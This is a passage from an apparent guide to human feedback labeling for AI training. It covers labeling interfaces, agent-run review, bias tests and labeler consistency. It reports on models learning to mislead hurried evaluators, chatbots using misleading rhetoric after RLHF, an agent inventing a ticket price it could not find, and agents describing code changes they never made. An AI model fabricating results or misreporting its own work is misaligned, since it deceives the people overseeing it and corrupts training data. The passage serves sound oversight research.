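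The prompts worked under favorable conditions. The researchers had told participants what the robot should do, and the software could always identify which feature needed attention. In simulations where the labeler judged only the features named in the prompt, the benefit sometimes faded or reversed as the labeler gave more answers. The answers showed that the robot should stay away from the person, but not how much this mattered compared with staying away from the laptop.

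Real labelers may not ignore the other features either. Suppose a labeler picks the path closer to the person because the other path passes over the laptop. Software that attributes the choice only to distance from the person will infer that the labeler wants the robot closer to people. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritize the named feature, and another liked balancing the features. Merker and colleagues propose adding features to the prompt as the robot learns, though they haven't tested when to do this or whether changing the instructions partway through would confuse people.

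## Helping labelers judge long texts and agent runs

Naming one feature to watch helps when labelers can take in the rest of the scene at a glance. They can't do that with a 2,000-word answer or the log of an hour-long agent run. They read part of it, forget some of what they read, and judge the rest by what is easy to see, such as length, polish or a confident summary at the end. Designers can cut video into shorter clips, but labelers often can't judge an answer from only half of it.

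### How people judge what they haven't fully read

People often decide before they finish reading. In the experiment with blurred text, de Langis and colleagues found that people skipped an average of 22 words in the response they rejected and 16 in the one they chose. They suspect that people spot the weaker response early and then read less of it. This saves time when the first impression is right, but it can also lead a labeler to reject a response for its clumsy opening without reading its correct conclusion.

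*compar:IA* (2026), about a French government website where people compare chatbots, describes a similar "prefix bias", in which the first part of an answer influences the vote too much. It also lists tone, emojis, formatting and chatbot speed as possible influences.

Length also has a large effect. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to legal tasks, and the researchers had arranged in advance which answer was better. For 300 further comparisons, the researchers regenerated the worse answer to reverse which of the two was longer. They estimate that about 66% of people's advantage over guessing was associated with length. For example, if people had picked the better answer 68% of the time, length would account for about 12 of the 18 percentage points above chance.

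Labelers are sometimes right to prefer the longer answer. A careful legal answer, for example, needs space to cover exceptions. Length is therefore a fairly good sign of quality, but it stops being one once training rewards it, because the chatbot can then produce long answers that cover nothing extra.

Time limits make shortcuts more tempting. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to check an answer about a passage of several thousand words, or ten minutes to check a computer program. After RLHF, the models' output was correct hardly any more often, but people approved more of it, including a larger share of the wrong output.

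Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the code for the training half of this study had major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and its reward easy to exploit. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. So the study is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people.

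The paper's evidence about hurried judgment is more reliable, because bugs in the RLHF training can't explain it. Even before that training, people with three minutes got about 40% of two-choice questions wrong, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025), a newer test of how RLHF changes a chatbot's language, found that more than 80% of responses got the highest possible rating after training, an increase of 48%. In a shopping task, the chatbot also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unsupported claims and true statements chosen to mislead. The test didn't vary how much time evaluators had, so it can't show whether more careful reading would have prevented this.

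### Splitting answers into claims

Instead of asking people to read more carefully, a designer can rearrange the text. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, built a screen for comparing two chatbot answers that does this in three steps:

1. GPT-4 splits each sentence into claims with one piece of information each. A sentence about an actor who has written and directed two short films becomes one claim about writing and one about directing. The instructions tell GPT-4 to use only words from the original, though it sometimes adds or changes a few.
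2. Another model scores each claim from 0 to 1 for its relevance to the conversation. The screen shows less relevant claims in a lighter gray that people can still read.
3. The software looks for similar claims in the two answers and links them with a line and a keyword. Pointing at the keyword highlights both claims and the sentences they came from.

The claims stay in their original order unless the labeler sorts them by relevance. Both full answers remain on the screen, and the labeler can hide the claims.

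Shi and colleagues first tested the idea on simulated labelers. A language model scored each answer for helpfulness, either as a whole or claim by claim. The simulated labeler then chose between answers using the usual logistic formula, with the gap between their scores multiplied by a number $\beta$, so a lower $\beta$ made choices more random. When $\beta$ was below 2, claim-by-claim scoring always beat scoring whole answers.

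Part of this advantage may come from summing the scores. The paper calls the claim-by-claim score an average, but its formula is a sum, which widens the gap between two answers' scores and makes the labeler look more reliable. Suppose two whole answers score 0.7 and 0.6. At $\beta = 2$, the labeler picks the better one 55% of the time. If each answer instead has eight claims with those same scores, the sums are 5.6 and 4.8, and the labeler picks the better one 83% of the time.

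The test on people is therefore more informative. Shi and colleagues recruited 160 people online, who each compared five pairs of answers on the new screen and five on a plain one. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. A participant's choice counted as correct if it matched the preference in the dataset.

| | Plain text | DxHF | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
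| Matching answers, all 160 people | 61.6% | 66.3% | 4.7 points ($p = 0.03$) |
| Matching answers, 138 people who were sometimes unsure | – | – | 6.4 points ($p = 0.006$) |
| Average time per comparison | – | – | 18 seconds longer |

The gain is one more matching answer in about every 21 comparisons, which together take six extra minutes. This compares well with collecting more labels. A majority vote of three people using plain text would match about 67% of the time, if everyone were equally accurate on every pair and made independent mistakes. But the vote requires two more comparisons per pair, and those would take longer than the extra 18 seconds.

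However, the study used only ten pairs. The significance test shows that the result would probably hold for other people judging those pairs, but it doesn't show whether the result would hold for other pairs. The researchers had also removed pairs whose lengths differed by more than 30 words and questions that needed specialist knowledge. The study therefore didn't test whether the screen stops people from choosing the longer answer, or whether it helps with difficult technical texts.

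Participants liked the screen for complicated questions but often found it distracting for simple ones. A team could offer it only for long answers, although the list of claims from a very long answer is itself tiring to read.

To find out which features mattered, Shi and colleagues had another 36 people use three versions, with three comparisons on each:

| Version | Usefulness (1–5) | Matching answers |
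|---|---|---|
| Full screen | 4.31 | 66.7% |
| Without links | 3.94 | 65.7% |
| Without fading | 3.81 | 63% |

The ratings differed significantly overall. The percentages correspond to 72, 71 and 68 matching answers out of 108, so the differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The experiment had no plain-text version, so it can't show how much of the benefit comes from splitting the text into claims.

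### What counts as a correct answer

The most important objection to the 160-person result is that the study took its "correct" answers from earlier votes by people who had read plain text. Those people could also skim, forget what they had read and favor confident answers. If the new screen helps someone notice an error that the earlier voters missed, the study counts that as a mistake.

The true gain in accuracy could be larger or smaller than the 4.7-point gain in agreement with the earlier votes. Suppose the earlier votes were right 75% of the time, and the new labelers' mistakes were unrelated to the earlier ones. Labelers who matched 61.6% and 66.3% of the votes would then be right 73% and 83% of the time, a gain of about 9 points. But if the old and new labelers tended to make the same mistake, some of the 4.7 points could come from new labelers making that mistake more often. Shi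 and colleagues say that the screen brought answers closer to the consensus, which fits both possibilities.

A better test would use answers in which experts had checked every fact or researchers had planted errors. The researchers could then report separately how often people missed an error and how often they objected to something correct.

Splitting a text into claims also removes information. Shi and colleagues warn that their screen isn't suited to judging the coherence, tone or style of a whole text. Every claim in a set of first-aid instructions can be true while the steps are in a dangerous order. A reply to a grieving person can contain all the right facts and still be cruel. One participant pointed out that people might analyze the claims without reading the text as a whole.

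Like the FARPLS chart of unusual features, the fading could mislead many labelers at once, for example by graying out a warning about side effects. The researchers tried to limit this risk by keeping the full text available, but they didn't measure how often people read it. A designer could ask about tone and coherence before showing the claims, so that labelers read the original at least once.

### Checking what an agent did

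An AI agent's final answer may be a single number, but judging it can require looking through dozens of web pages and commands. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people do this, with 12 participants in each. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and displays a list of its steps with screenshots.

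In the first study, people gave the agent several tasks and checked its work. They found the list of steps long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that changed the result. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent had made up an estimate for the price of a child's ticket because it couldn't find the real one, and only three people noticed.

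Reading the log wasn't always enough either. When one participant ordered a pizza, the log listed three items in the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two.

The second study compared three ways to summarize a finished run. A flowchart showed the main steps. A short text explained the result and linked to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that the family would bring no guests.

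| Summary | Accuracy when the agent was wrong | Accuracy when the agent was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

The researchers used different tasks for each summary, so the tasks may cause some of these differences. But people's explanations suggest that the flowchart itself has a weakness. When they approved a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent opened the right website and looked for the price, which is a sensible plan even if the agent then copied the wrong number.

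For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the requirements and assumptions to the list of steps. People could click a requirement to go to the evidence for it. Each person checked four answers on this screen and four on the original one, and half of the answers were wrong.

| | Original screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Time when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
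| Confidence when people missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The researchers found no meaningful improvement in accuracy. The gain was only two judgments out of 48, and the paper's averages imply that both involved correct answers that people had wrongly rejected on the original screen. People missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers on each screen.

The new screen therefore helped people find errors faster but didn't help them find more, and it made them more confident when they were wrong. If a team gave more weight to confident labels, using this screen could make its training data worse.

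One possible reason is the column of green check marks beside the requirements. The researchers added these marks by hand based on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a check mark even if the agent wrongly reported completing it. People also tended to verify the easy parts, such as arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. The study may underestimate the benefit of the new screen, though, because people could use the web to redo the task with either screen.

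### Why other studies found improvements

Two other studies found gains in accuracy, but on different tasks. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) tested a screen that separates an agent's reasoning, commands and files and shows how long each activity took. Eight people answered questions about finished runs, using this screen for one run and a standard screen for another. With the new screen they got 93% of the questions right, compared with 80%, and took 90 seconds per question instead of 145. They also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration.

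A single score of 50% on the standard screen accounts for some of the accuracy gap, since the average for that screen would be about 84% without it. The questions also asked people to look up facts, such as what the agent had spent its time on or which files it had produced. People need these facts to judge a run, but they can find them all and still not notice that the agent solved the wrong problem.

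Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, did ask people whether the agent had succeeded. Their software, Trace2Flow, turns a finished run into a diagram in which each box is a step and the lines show where the data went. Twenty people reviewed runs with and without the diagram. They judged the run correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with it (65%) and in 7 of 23 without it (30%). The benefit varied with the kind of error:

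| Error | Correct without diagram | Correct with diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of news articles went to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The prompt left out a required list of nonfiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent read the old customer reviews but didn't use them to remove duplicates | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| The agent accepted a fictional place as being in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

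A diagram of the data makes it easy to see that something went to the wrong place, but not that a place doesn't exist. This may partly explain the difference from the third Magentic-UI study, where the tasks were web research questions and an error could lie in a single fact.

Accuracy also depended on how people used the evidence. Those who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10 sessions, and the two who looked only at the diagram were both wrong. People who compared sources, such as the prompt and the output, were right in 17 of 23 sessions. Careful people may be more likely to compare sources, so telling everyone to do it might improve accuracy by less than this difference.

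A bigger problem is that every run in the study contained an error. Someone who rejected every run would have scored 100%, so the results don't show whether a screen helps people find errors or only makes them suspicious. A labeling pilot needs to include successful runs too.

*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied much longer runs, in which an agent spent an average of 84 minutes researching a scientific question and produced about 170 items, such as papers, hypotheses and reports. The Atlas interface shows each run as a tree, including the directions the agent postponed or ruled out. Fourteen researchers each reviewed one run with Atlas and one with an ordinary chat screen. Their median NASA-TLX workload score was 8.8 out of 20 with Atlas and 12.0 without it, and they felt they understood the agent's decisions better with Atlas.

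The chat screen contained the same information about abandoned directions, so the improvement came from making that information easier to find. But Suh and colleagues didn't measure whether people judged the runs more accurately. A feeling of understanding isn't evidence of better labels, since people in the Magentic-UI study became more confident without catching more errors.

All of these studies of agent runs tested people checking finished work, and none used the judgments as training labels. The difference matters because a labeler may have to choose the better of two failed runs, and may judge hundreds of runs in a week.

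### When a summary hides the error

An AI summary of the run gives labelers less to read, but they may then stop looking at anything else. *First Impressions* (2026) cites evidence that people who see an AI summary are less likely to click on the links below it. A link to the full record is therefore a weak safeguard if the summary appears to answer the question.

Summaries of agent work can also be wrong. *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 23,247 code changes that agents submitted with their own descriptions. The most common mismatch was a description of a change that wasn't in the code. In a week-long trial of Atlas, one user concluded from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, then saw in the tree that the agent had failed to get the dataset.

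Summaries seem to contain more mistakes when they cover more material at once. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) checked the parts of three AI research systems for unsupported statements and wrong citations. Parts that condensed one document at a time had mistake rates of 1–15%. When one system summarized all the documents from a search together, the rate was 62%. The same system's excerpts from single documents had a rate of 4%, so a worse model probably doesn't fully explain the difference. This is a reason to summarize an agent's run step by step and let the labeler combine the steps, though the study didn't test that.

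AI judges are also less accurate on long runs, so replacing labelers with them doesn't avoid the problem. *OSReward* (2026) tested AI judges on runs by agents that operate a computer. Accuracy fell from 76% to 57% when runs had more than 16 steps, and the judges approved 37% of failed long runs, compared with 20% of failed shorter ones. The judges received only the last five screenshots, which often can't show whether an agent completed a long task. In another test, varying the number of final screenshots from 1 to 16 made no consistent difference.

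An AI assistant may help more by collecting evidence than by giving a verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) examines human raters who get help from an AI fact-checker on the cases where the AI is least confident. The AI was less accurate than people on those cases, so following its verdict could make the ratings worse, but the quotes and search results it found could still be useful.

### Choosing what to show the labeler

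It is best to divide a factual answer into claims, because one false claim can decide the label, and an agent run into steps, because the labeler needs to see which action caused a failure. For agent runs, the screen should show the task's requirements first and link each one to the relevant steps, so that the labeler has something specific to check. If the list of steps comes first and seems reasonable, it can make a wrong result look right.

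The requirements should come from the task, before anyone sees the result. If the agent writes them afterward, it can leave out any it failed to meet. Check marks and other records should come from something the agent can't edit, such as the contents of the shopping cart. Estes and colleagues propose a similar rule for code, with summaries that cite the step behind every item, separate the agent's claims from recorded results, and show whether each test came with the project or was written by the agent. They haven't tested these summaries on reviewers yet.

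Assumptions need their own list because they often decide whether an answer is right. At the aquarium, where visitors had to tick a box to get the Washington State residents' price, Magentic-UI assumed that the family lived out of state. It assumed that the family did live in Washington when a children's museum listed all its prices on one page. Labelers who imagine different families will disagree about the answer even when the calculation is correct. The instructions should specify which assumptions are acceptable, or tell labelers to mark down an agent that should have asked.

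Each item in the summary should link to the exact step in the raw record rather than to the top of a long log. These links help only if labelers have enough time to use them. Paying per label gives labelers a reason to skip the evidence, so teams should pay for the time that checking takes and record how often labelers open the links.

Before using AI-written summaries, the team should test them on runs known to have failed. Suppose the summaries mention the failure in 85 of 100 such runs, and labelers reject those 85. Labelers open the full record in 3 of the other 15, find the failure each time, and approve the remaining 12. The overall miss rate is only 12%. But if those 15 runs were the only ones in which the agent invented a missing price, labelers approved 80% of the runs with invented prices, and training on their labels could teach the agent to invent more.

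## Testing a feedback task for bias

A team can test the whole labeling task the same way it tests a summary, by trying it on cases where the team already knows what happened. Known answers matter because labelers can agree perfectly with one another and with their own earlier answers and still be wrong. The table lists six tests in the order a team would normally run them.

| Test | Error it detects | Error it misses |
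|---|---|---|
| Pairs with known answers | Mistakes that most labelers share | Kinds of mistake that nobody thought to include |
| Repeated pairs | Guessing and unstable opinions | Mistakes people make the same way every time |
| Swapped positions | A preference for one side of the screen | Anything unrelated to position |
| Reworded questions | Answers that depend on the wording | A misreading that both wordings cause |
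| Two versions of the task | Bias from whatever differs between the versions | Bias that both versions cause |
| Checks over a session | Answers that change with time | Bias present from the first pair |

### Pairs with known answers

The known answer has to come from something labelers don't see, such as the simulator's crash log, the full recording, or an error the team planted. It can't come from other people's answers to the same task, because those people may share the labelers' bias. Developers often test a reward model on labels they held back from training, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that this can't reveal a bias shared by the people who supplied the training and test labels.

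The team should score each kind of mistake separately, since a decent overall score can hide a mistake that most labelers make. Forty pairs that test the same kind of mistake are enough to reveal a serious problem. If labelers get 30% of them right, the margin of error is about 14 points, so they are clearly doing worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

To find mistakes that nobody thought of, the team can pick ordinary pairs at random and check the full record. If a hidden failure affects 5% of pairs, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one affected pair.

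### Repeated pairs

Showing people some pairs twice measures how stable their answers are. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between the two showings, and giving each person at least 15–20 repeats. On a $5,000 labeling budget, repeating 5% of the items costs another $250.

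With only twenty repeats, someone who gives the same answer 80% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 62% to 98%. The results are more useful when the team pools them to compare tasks or kinds of pairs rather than individual people.

Like agreement between labelers, repeats can't separate good labelers from misled ones, because both can be equally consistent.

When someone labels the same items twice, the direction of the changes can show whether their standard has moved. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style in research papers, two annotators each labeled 80 items a second time without knowing it. One kept 61 labels and the other kept 67. The first changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, while the second changed two to "annoying" and none away. Neither result suggests a shift, but with so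 few changes, only a large shift would be noticeable.

### The position test

Suppose a team randomizes which clip goes on the left and collects answers to 400 pairs, without ties. Labelers choose the left clip 224 times, or 56%. Because the better clip is equally likely to be on either side, labelers with no side preference should choose the left about 200 times. The standard error and the $z$ score are

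$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{400}} = 0.025 \qquad z = \frac{0.56-0.50}{0.025} = 2.4$$

Chance alone would produce a gap this large, in one direction or the other, about 1.6% of the time.

This calculation treats the 400 answers as independent. If ten people gave 40 answers each, and the correlation between answers from the same person is 0.05, $z$ falls to 1.4. The team should also count left choices for each person. A single labeler who always clicked left would account for 20 of the 24 extra left choices. Counting by person also reveals preferences that cancel in the total, such as when half the people favor the left and half the right.

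Suppose that in every pair, 80% of labelers would prefer the better clip if position had no effect. If they choose the left clip 56% of the time, the left side has an advantage of about 0.38 reward points. When sides are assigned at random, this advantage reduces the share who choose the better clip only from 80% to 79%. But if one system's clips were always on the left, that system would win 59% of comparisons against an equally good one.

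A test for position bias doesn't work unless the order of the responses is randomized. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset in which people preferred the second chatbot response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. With about 7,100 preferences, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Position bias could explain it, but the researchers say that stronger models may have written more of the second responses.

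A more sensitive test shows each pair twice, with the sides switched. Suppose the team uses its 400 answers on 200 pairs, and labelers again choose the left 224 times. Under the same assumptions, they would choose the left both times in about 45 pairs, the right both times in 21, and the same clip both times in 134. Comparing the 45 with the 21 gives a $z$ of about 3, because differences in quality between the clips no longer add noise. However, the team collects labels on half as many pairs.

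*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) extends this test to tasks with a tie button by counting pairs with a tie in only one order separately from pairs with a tie in both. When its AI judges had to pick a winner, they chose the same side twice in 24–53% of pairs. People were much more consistent in *PARIKSHA* (2024), which repeated 10% of its comparisons of chatbot answers with the sides switched. Their verdicts stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average, and they didn't clearly favor either side.

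### Reworded questions

Two questions that mean the same thing should get the same answers. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest testing this with pairs such as "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" Changing "Is this response accurate?" to "Is this response accurate and complete?" isn't a fair test, because the second question also covers completeness.

Rewording the material that people judge can show whether their ratings depend on the wording. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, 100 people rated requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. The requests included three pairs that asked for much the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two ratings for a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request with different technical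 terms.

The averages show whether more labels would help. For two versions of a question about finding security holes in an app, 22% of people changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3. These changes mostly cancel out. For the reactor requests, the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7, so the wording moved people in the same direction, and more people would give the same gap. (One researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and some people may have thought that the first reactor request really was more dangerous.)

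Labelers can misunderstand both wordings in the same way. If everyone takes "helpful" and "assist effectively" to mean "informative", their answers will match even if the developer also wanted them to consider kindness. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10–20 labelers about how they reached their judgments.

### Whether to drop inconsistent labelers

A team that finds unstable answers may want to drop the people who gave them. Whether it should depends on why they are unstable. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response:

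- A non-attitude comes from someone who has no opinion but answers because the task demands it.
- A constructed preference is one that the person forms on the spot, based on whatever stands out.
- A measurement artifact comes from a problem with the task, such as a confusing scale or a labeler who misread the text.
- A genuine preference reflects a real view, though the person may still be unsure about it.

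One proposal is to measure whether people give the same answer at different times, under different wordings and in different orders, and whether their answers to different questions about one issue are consistent. Under this proposal, ratings within 15 points of each other on a 100-point scale count as the same.

They applied the first measure to PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies. Among 683 pairs of similar exchanges scored by the same person, 136 had scores at least 15 points apart. But only 65 of the 136 had the same reply, and scoring different replies differently isn't inconsistent. In 44 cases, the prompt, the reply and the chatbot were all identical.

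The researchers classified 25 of these 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another was asked to score a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and gave it 87 and then 54. That answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

These proportions describe only answers that changed, so they don't mean that 57% of all RLHF labels reflect non-attitudes. The classification also depended partly on the subject. The researchers considered a stable preference about a greeting implausible, which helps explain why they classified all 18 cases with generic content as non-attitudes.

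For PluriHarms, they measured inconsistency differently. They grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each person and theme

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings}}$$

They report that filtering out the less consistent people changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. They also report that it shifted average ratings by 13.2 points, but that figure is the gap between the more and less consistent halves. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

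In a simulation with panels of five raters, 17 verdicts flipped when the panels came only from the more consistent half of raters, compared with using everyone, and 11 flipped when they came only from the less consistent half. Verdicts on requests that split people almost evenly can flip after any change in the panel, so the useful comparison is with the number of flips after dropping the same number of people at random.

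Filtering may also remove real viewpoints. The less consistent half of raters rated requests as less harmful, so removing these raters makes the labels stricter. Their ratings may have varied for good reasons, because the measure compares different requests within a theme. Someone who gives harm ratings of 5 to a question about how schools record grades and 95 to a request for a child's home address sensibly distinguishes the two, but has a higher variance than someone who gives both 95.

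Demographic and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so filtering is less likely to remove a particular social group. It could still remove people who share a more permissive view of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering on these measures improves reward models.

It is safer to judge consistency from exact repeats and to check whether removing people changes the average verdict. If it does, the team should read the disputed cases before removing anyone. An unstable answer about a greeting probably contains little information, whereas a person who chooses A over B three times out of four may have a real but weak preference, which the Bradley-Terry formula can use.

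### Two versions of the task

The next test randomly assigns labelers to two reasonable versions of the task and gives both groups the same pairs. Without random assignment, experienced labelers might all end up with one version. If the two groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, at least one version is affecting the answers. The known-answer pairs can then show which version is more accurate.

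Kern and colleagues used this design for their five versions of a tweet-labeling task. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes the same labels and reports that the share of tweets labeled offensive had a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points across the versions, compared with 2.7 points for hate speech.

Reiter and colleagues also had seven AI models label the tweets in 12 versions of the task. When they reran a model on the same version, the labels had a median agreement of 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Labels from different versions had a median agreement of 0.76. Repeating one version would therefore have made the labels look more dependable than they were.

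AI models also can't replace people in this test. Asking about offensive language and hate speech together led people to label fewer tweets offensive, but it raised the share that AI models labeled offensive by almost 3 percentage points.

Reiter and colleagues recommend comparing at least two versions on the same items. The versions should differ in whatever the team most suspects.

### Comparing the reward models

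Agreement between labelers is a poor way to choose between two versions. The made-up pilot of a sidewalk delivery robot shows why. Assume that the people who watched whole episodes were right, and that the robot crashes in 10% of its runs before training. With $\beta = 2$ in the earlier formula for how strongly training favors high rewards, the results are:

| | 2-second clips | 4-second clips |
|---|---|---|
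| Pairs on which two labelers agree | 68% | 71% |
| Labelers who reject the robot that later crashes | 20% | 75% |
| Fitted reward for crashing compared with not crashing | +1.39 | −1.10 |
| Crash rate after training | 64% | 1% |

The two versions have almost the same agreement, but one produces a robot that usually crashes and the other produces a robot that rarely crashes.

A team can make this comparison with real labels before it trains a robot:

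1. Spend the same number of labeling hours on each version, since one may take longer per pair. Train several reward models on each set of labels, using different random starting points.
2. Test all the models on the known-answer pairs, and report each kind of mistake separately.
3. Test each model on labels held back from both versions, as Kern and colleagues did. This shows whether a model's score depends on which version supplied the test labels.
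4. Have each model choose the best of 64 new attempts for a range of tasks, and watch the full recordings of its choices. This gives an early idea of what training will reward.

The team also needs to know how much reward models differ by chance. It can split one version's labels into random halves and train a model on each. If those two models disagree as often as models trained on different versions do, with the same number of labels per model, the comparison hasn't shown a difference between the versions.

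### Changes over a session

Labels can be accurate at the start of a session and get worse later. For CIFAR-10H, a dataset of image labels, 2,571 crowd workers each labeled 200 images, with 10 attention checks mixed in. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines three of these workers whose accuracy changed during the session. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images, then got much worse and passed only 6 of the 10 checks. The other two changed more gradually and passed the checks. These three were chosen because their accuracy changed, so they don't show how common the problem is.

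A team can detect a fall in accuracy during a session by spreading known-answer pairs evenly over it and shuffling their order, so that the later pairs aren't harder. The team has to pool many people's answers, because reliably detecting a fall from 80% to 70% takes about 290 known-answer judgments in each half of the session. If each person answers five in each half, 58 people are enough.

Longer projects need the same check from week to week. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports on three students who labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first of seven main batches to 0.60 in the last. Agreement over the whole project was 0.76, which counts as "excellent" by a common standard, so anyone checking only that figure would have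 missed the decline. Two of the students also gave longer and longer runs of the same label.

Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three students labeled within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that exams and deadlines led the students to spread out their work in the later batches. The students were supposed to work independently, but those who labeled the same tweet within a minute may have been talking to one another. If so, some of the early agreement wasn't a sign of quality. The tweets had no known correct labels, so it's unclear how much accuracy fell.

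A change between days can also look like gradual drift. For one annotator in the study of writing style, the share of "annoying" labels on one group of papers rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches, but stayed flat within each. Because the items came in random order, the shift affected all groups of papers about equally and had little effect on comparisons between them.

### Response time

Response time is easy to record, but it is a weak indicator of label quality. In *Much Ado About Time* (2016), 674 crowd workers answered questions about videos. Time spent correlated at 0.23 with the share of correct labels that workers found and at 0.04 with the share of their labels that were right. In a study of student labelers, Abdulmumin and colleagues found no link between speed and agreement. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable.

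Response time might instead indicate how strong a preference is, since people tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better. *ResponseRank* tested this on MultiPref, a dataset of chatbot comparisons, by ranking each person's answers from fastest to slowest and training the reward model to predict larger reward gaps between the two options for faster answers. This worked poorly, but using agreement among four annotators to measure strength raised the score on a reward model benchmark by 3.0 points over the ordinary Bradley-Terry method.

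The recorded times may have been misleading because they included the time people spent rating strength, judging separate criteria and explaining their choices. Response time might work better on a screen with a single question. Until someone shows that it does, a team should use it mainly to catch answers given impossibly fast, such as a choice between two 4-second clips made after one second.

### Labelers' working state

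People may also judge differently when they are distressed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that labelers under sustained strain may come to prefer replies that immediately comfort and validate the user. They say the strain could come from other work, such as reviewing violent content, or from comparisons that involve abuse or suicide.

Direct evidence on how psychological strain affects preference labeling is limited. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, and it doesn't show that strain changed anyone's preferences between chatbot answers.

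The proposed audit checks timestamped labels for changes, for example after a run of distressing prompts, or across many labelers at once after a policy change. If the labels stay stable after the team accounts for topic, chatbot version and instructions, the hypothesis becomes less likely. A planned pilot would also measure comforting language in chatbot replies, but it can't show whether labelers' distress caused that language.

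A company that runs its own labeling can test this more directly by randomly varying whether people judge a set of ordinary conversations before or after a set of upsetting ones. These people should have proper support and be free to stop. If the order changes their answers, the company should separate the two kinds of work.

### Session limits and breaks

Some projects already limit how much people label. For *BanglaMemeX* (2026), people labeled memes for 45–50 minutes at a time, took a compulsory break of 10–15 minutes, and did about 40–50 memes a day. The researchers chose the daily limit because labelers said they became less attentive beyond it, but didn't compare it with other limits.

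*Give me a break!*, a meta-analysis of short breaks, found that they made people feel more energetic and less tired, by about a third of a standard deviation each. The effect on performance was 0.16 standard deviations and not statistically significant. A team can therefore justify breaks as a way to reduce fatigue, but shouldn't assume they will make labels more accurate.

Evidence is mixed on whether people make worse decisions after making many. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts, in which financial analysts were less accurate when they made many forecasts in a day. Baer and Schnall (2021), in *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, found that a bank's credit officers approved fewer loans around midday than early or late in the day. Steadily growing fatigue wouldn't explain why approvals recovered,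 but a lunch break might.

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) tested for decision fatigue in judgments by staff at a national medical advice line and found no evidence of it (*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*). They criticize earlier studies for analyzing existing records without registering their predictions in advance.

None of this evidence supports a particular limit on session length, such as one hour. A team can start with regular paid breaks and let labelers stop when they feel tired. To choose a maximum length, it can randomly assign labelers to one-hour or two-hour sessions and compare their accuracy on pairs with known answers in the last half hour of each session.

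## Correcting for remaining bias in the reward model

A team may find a bias only after paying for thousands of labels. If new labels cost too much, the team can try to change the formula that turns choices into rewards so that it also accounts for the labelers' mistakes. One such change replaces partial return with regret. Others add terms for random answers, screen position or uneven attention.

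### Random answers and screen position

Write $\Delta$ for the reward of segment 1 minus the reward of segment 2, and $\sigma$ for the logistic function. With the 10% chance of a random answer that Christiano and colleagues assumed, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{labeler prefers segment 1}) = 0.9\,\sigma(\Delta) + 0.05$$

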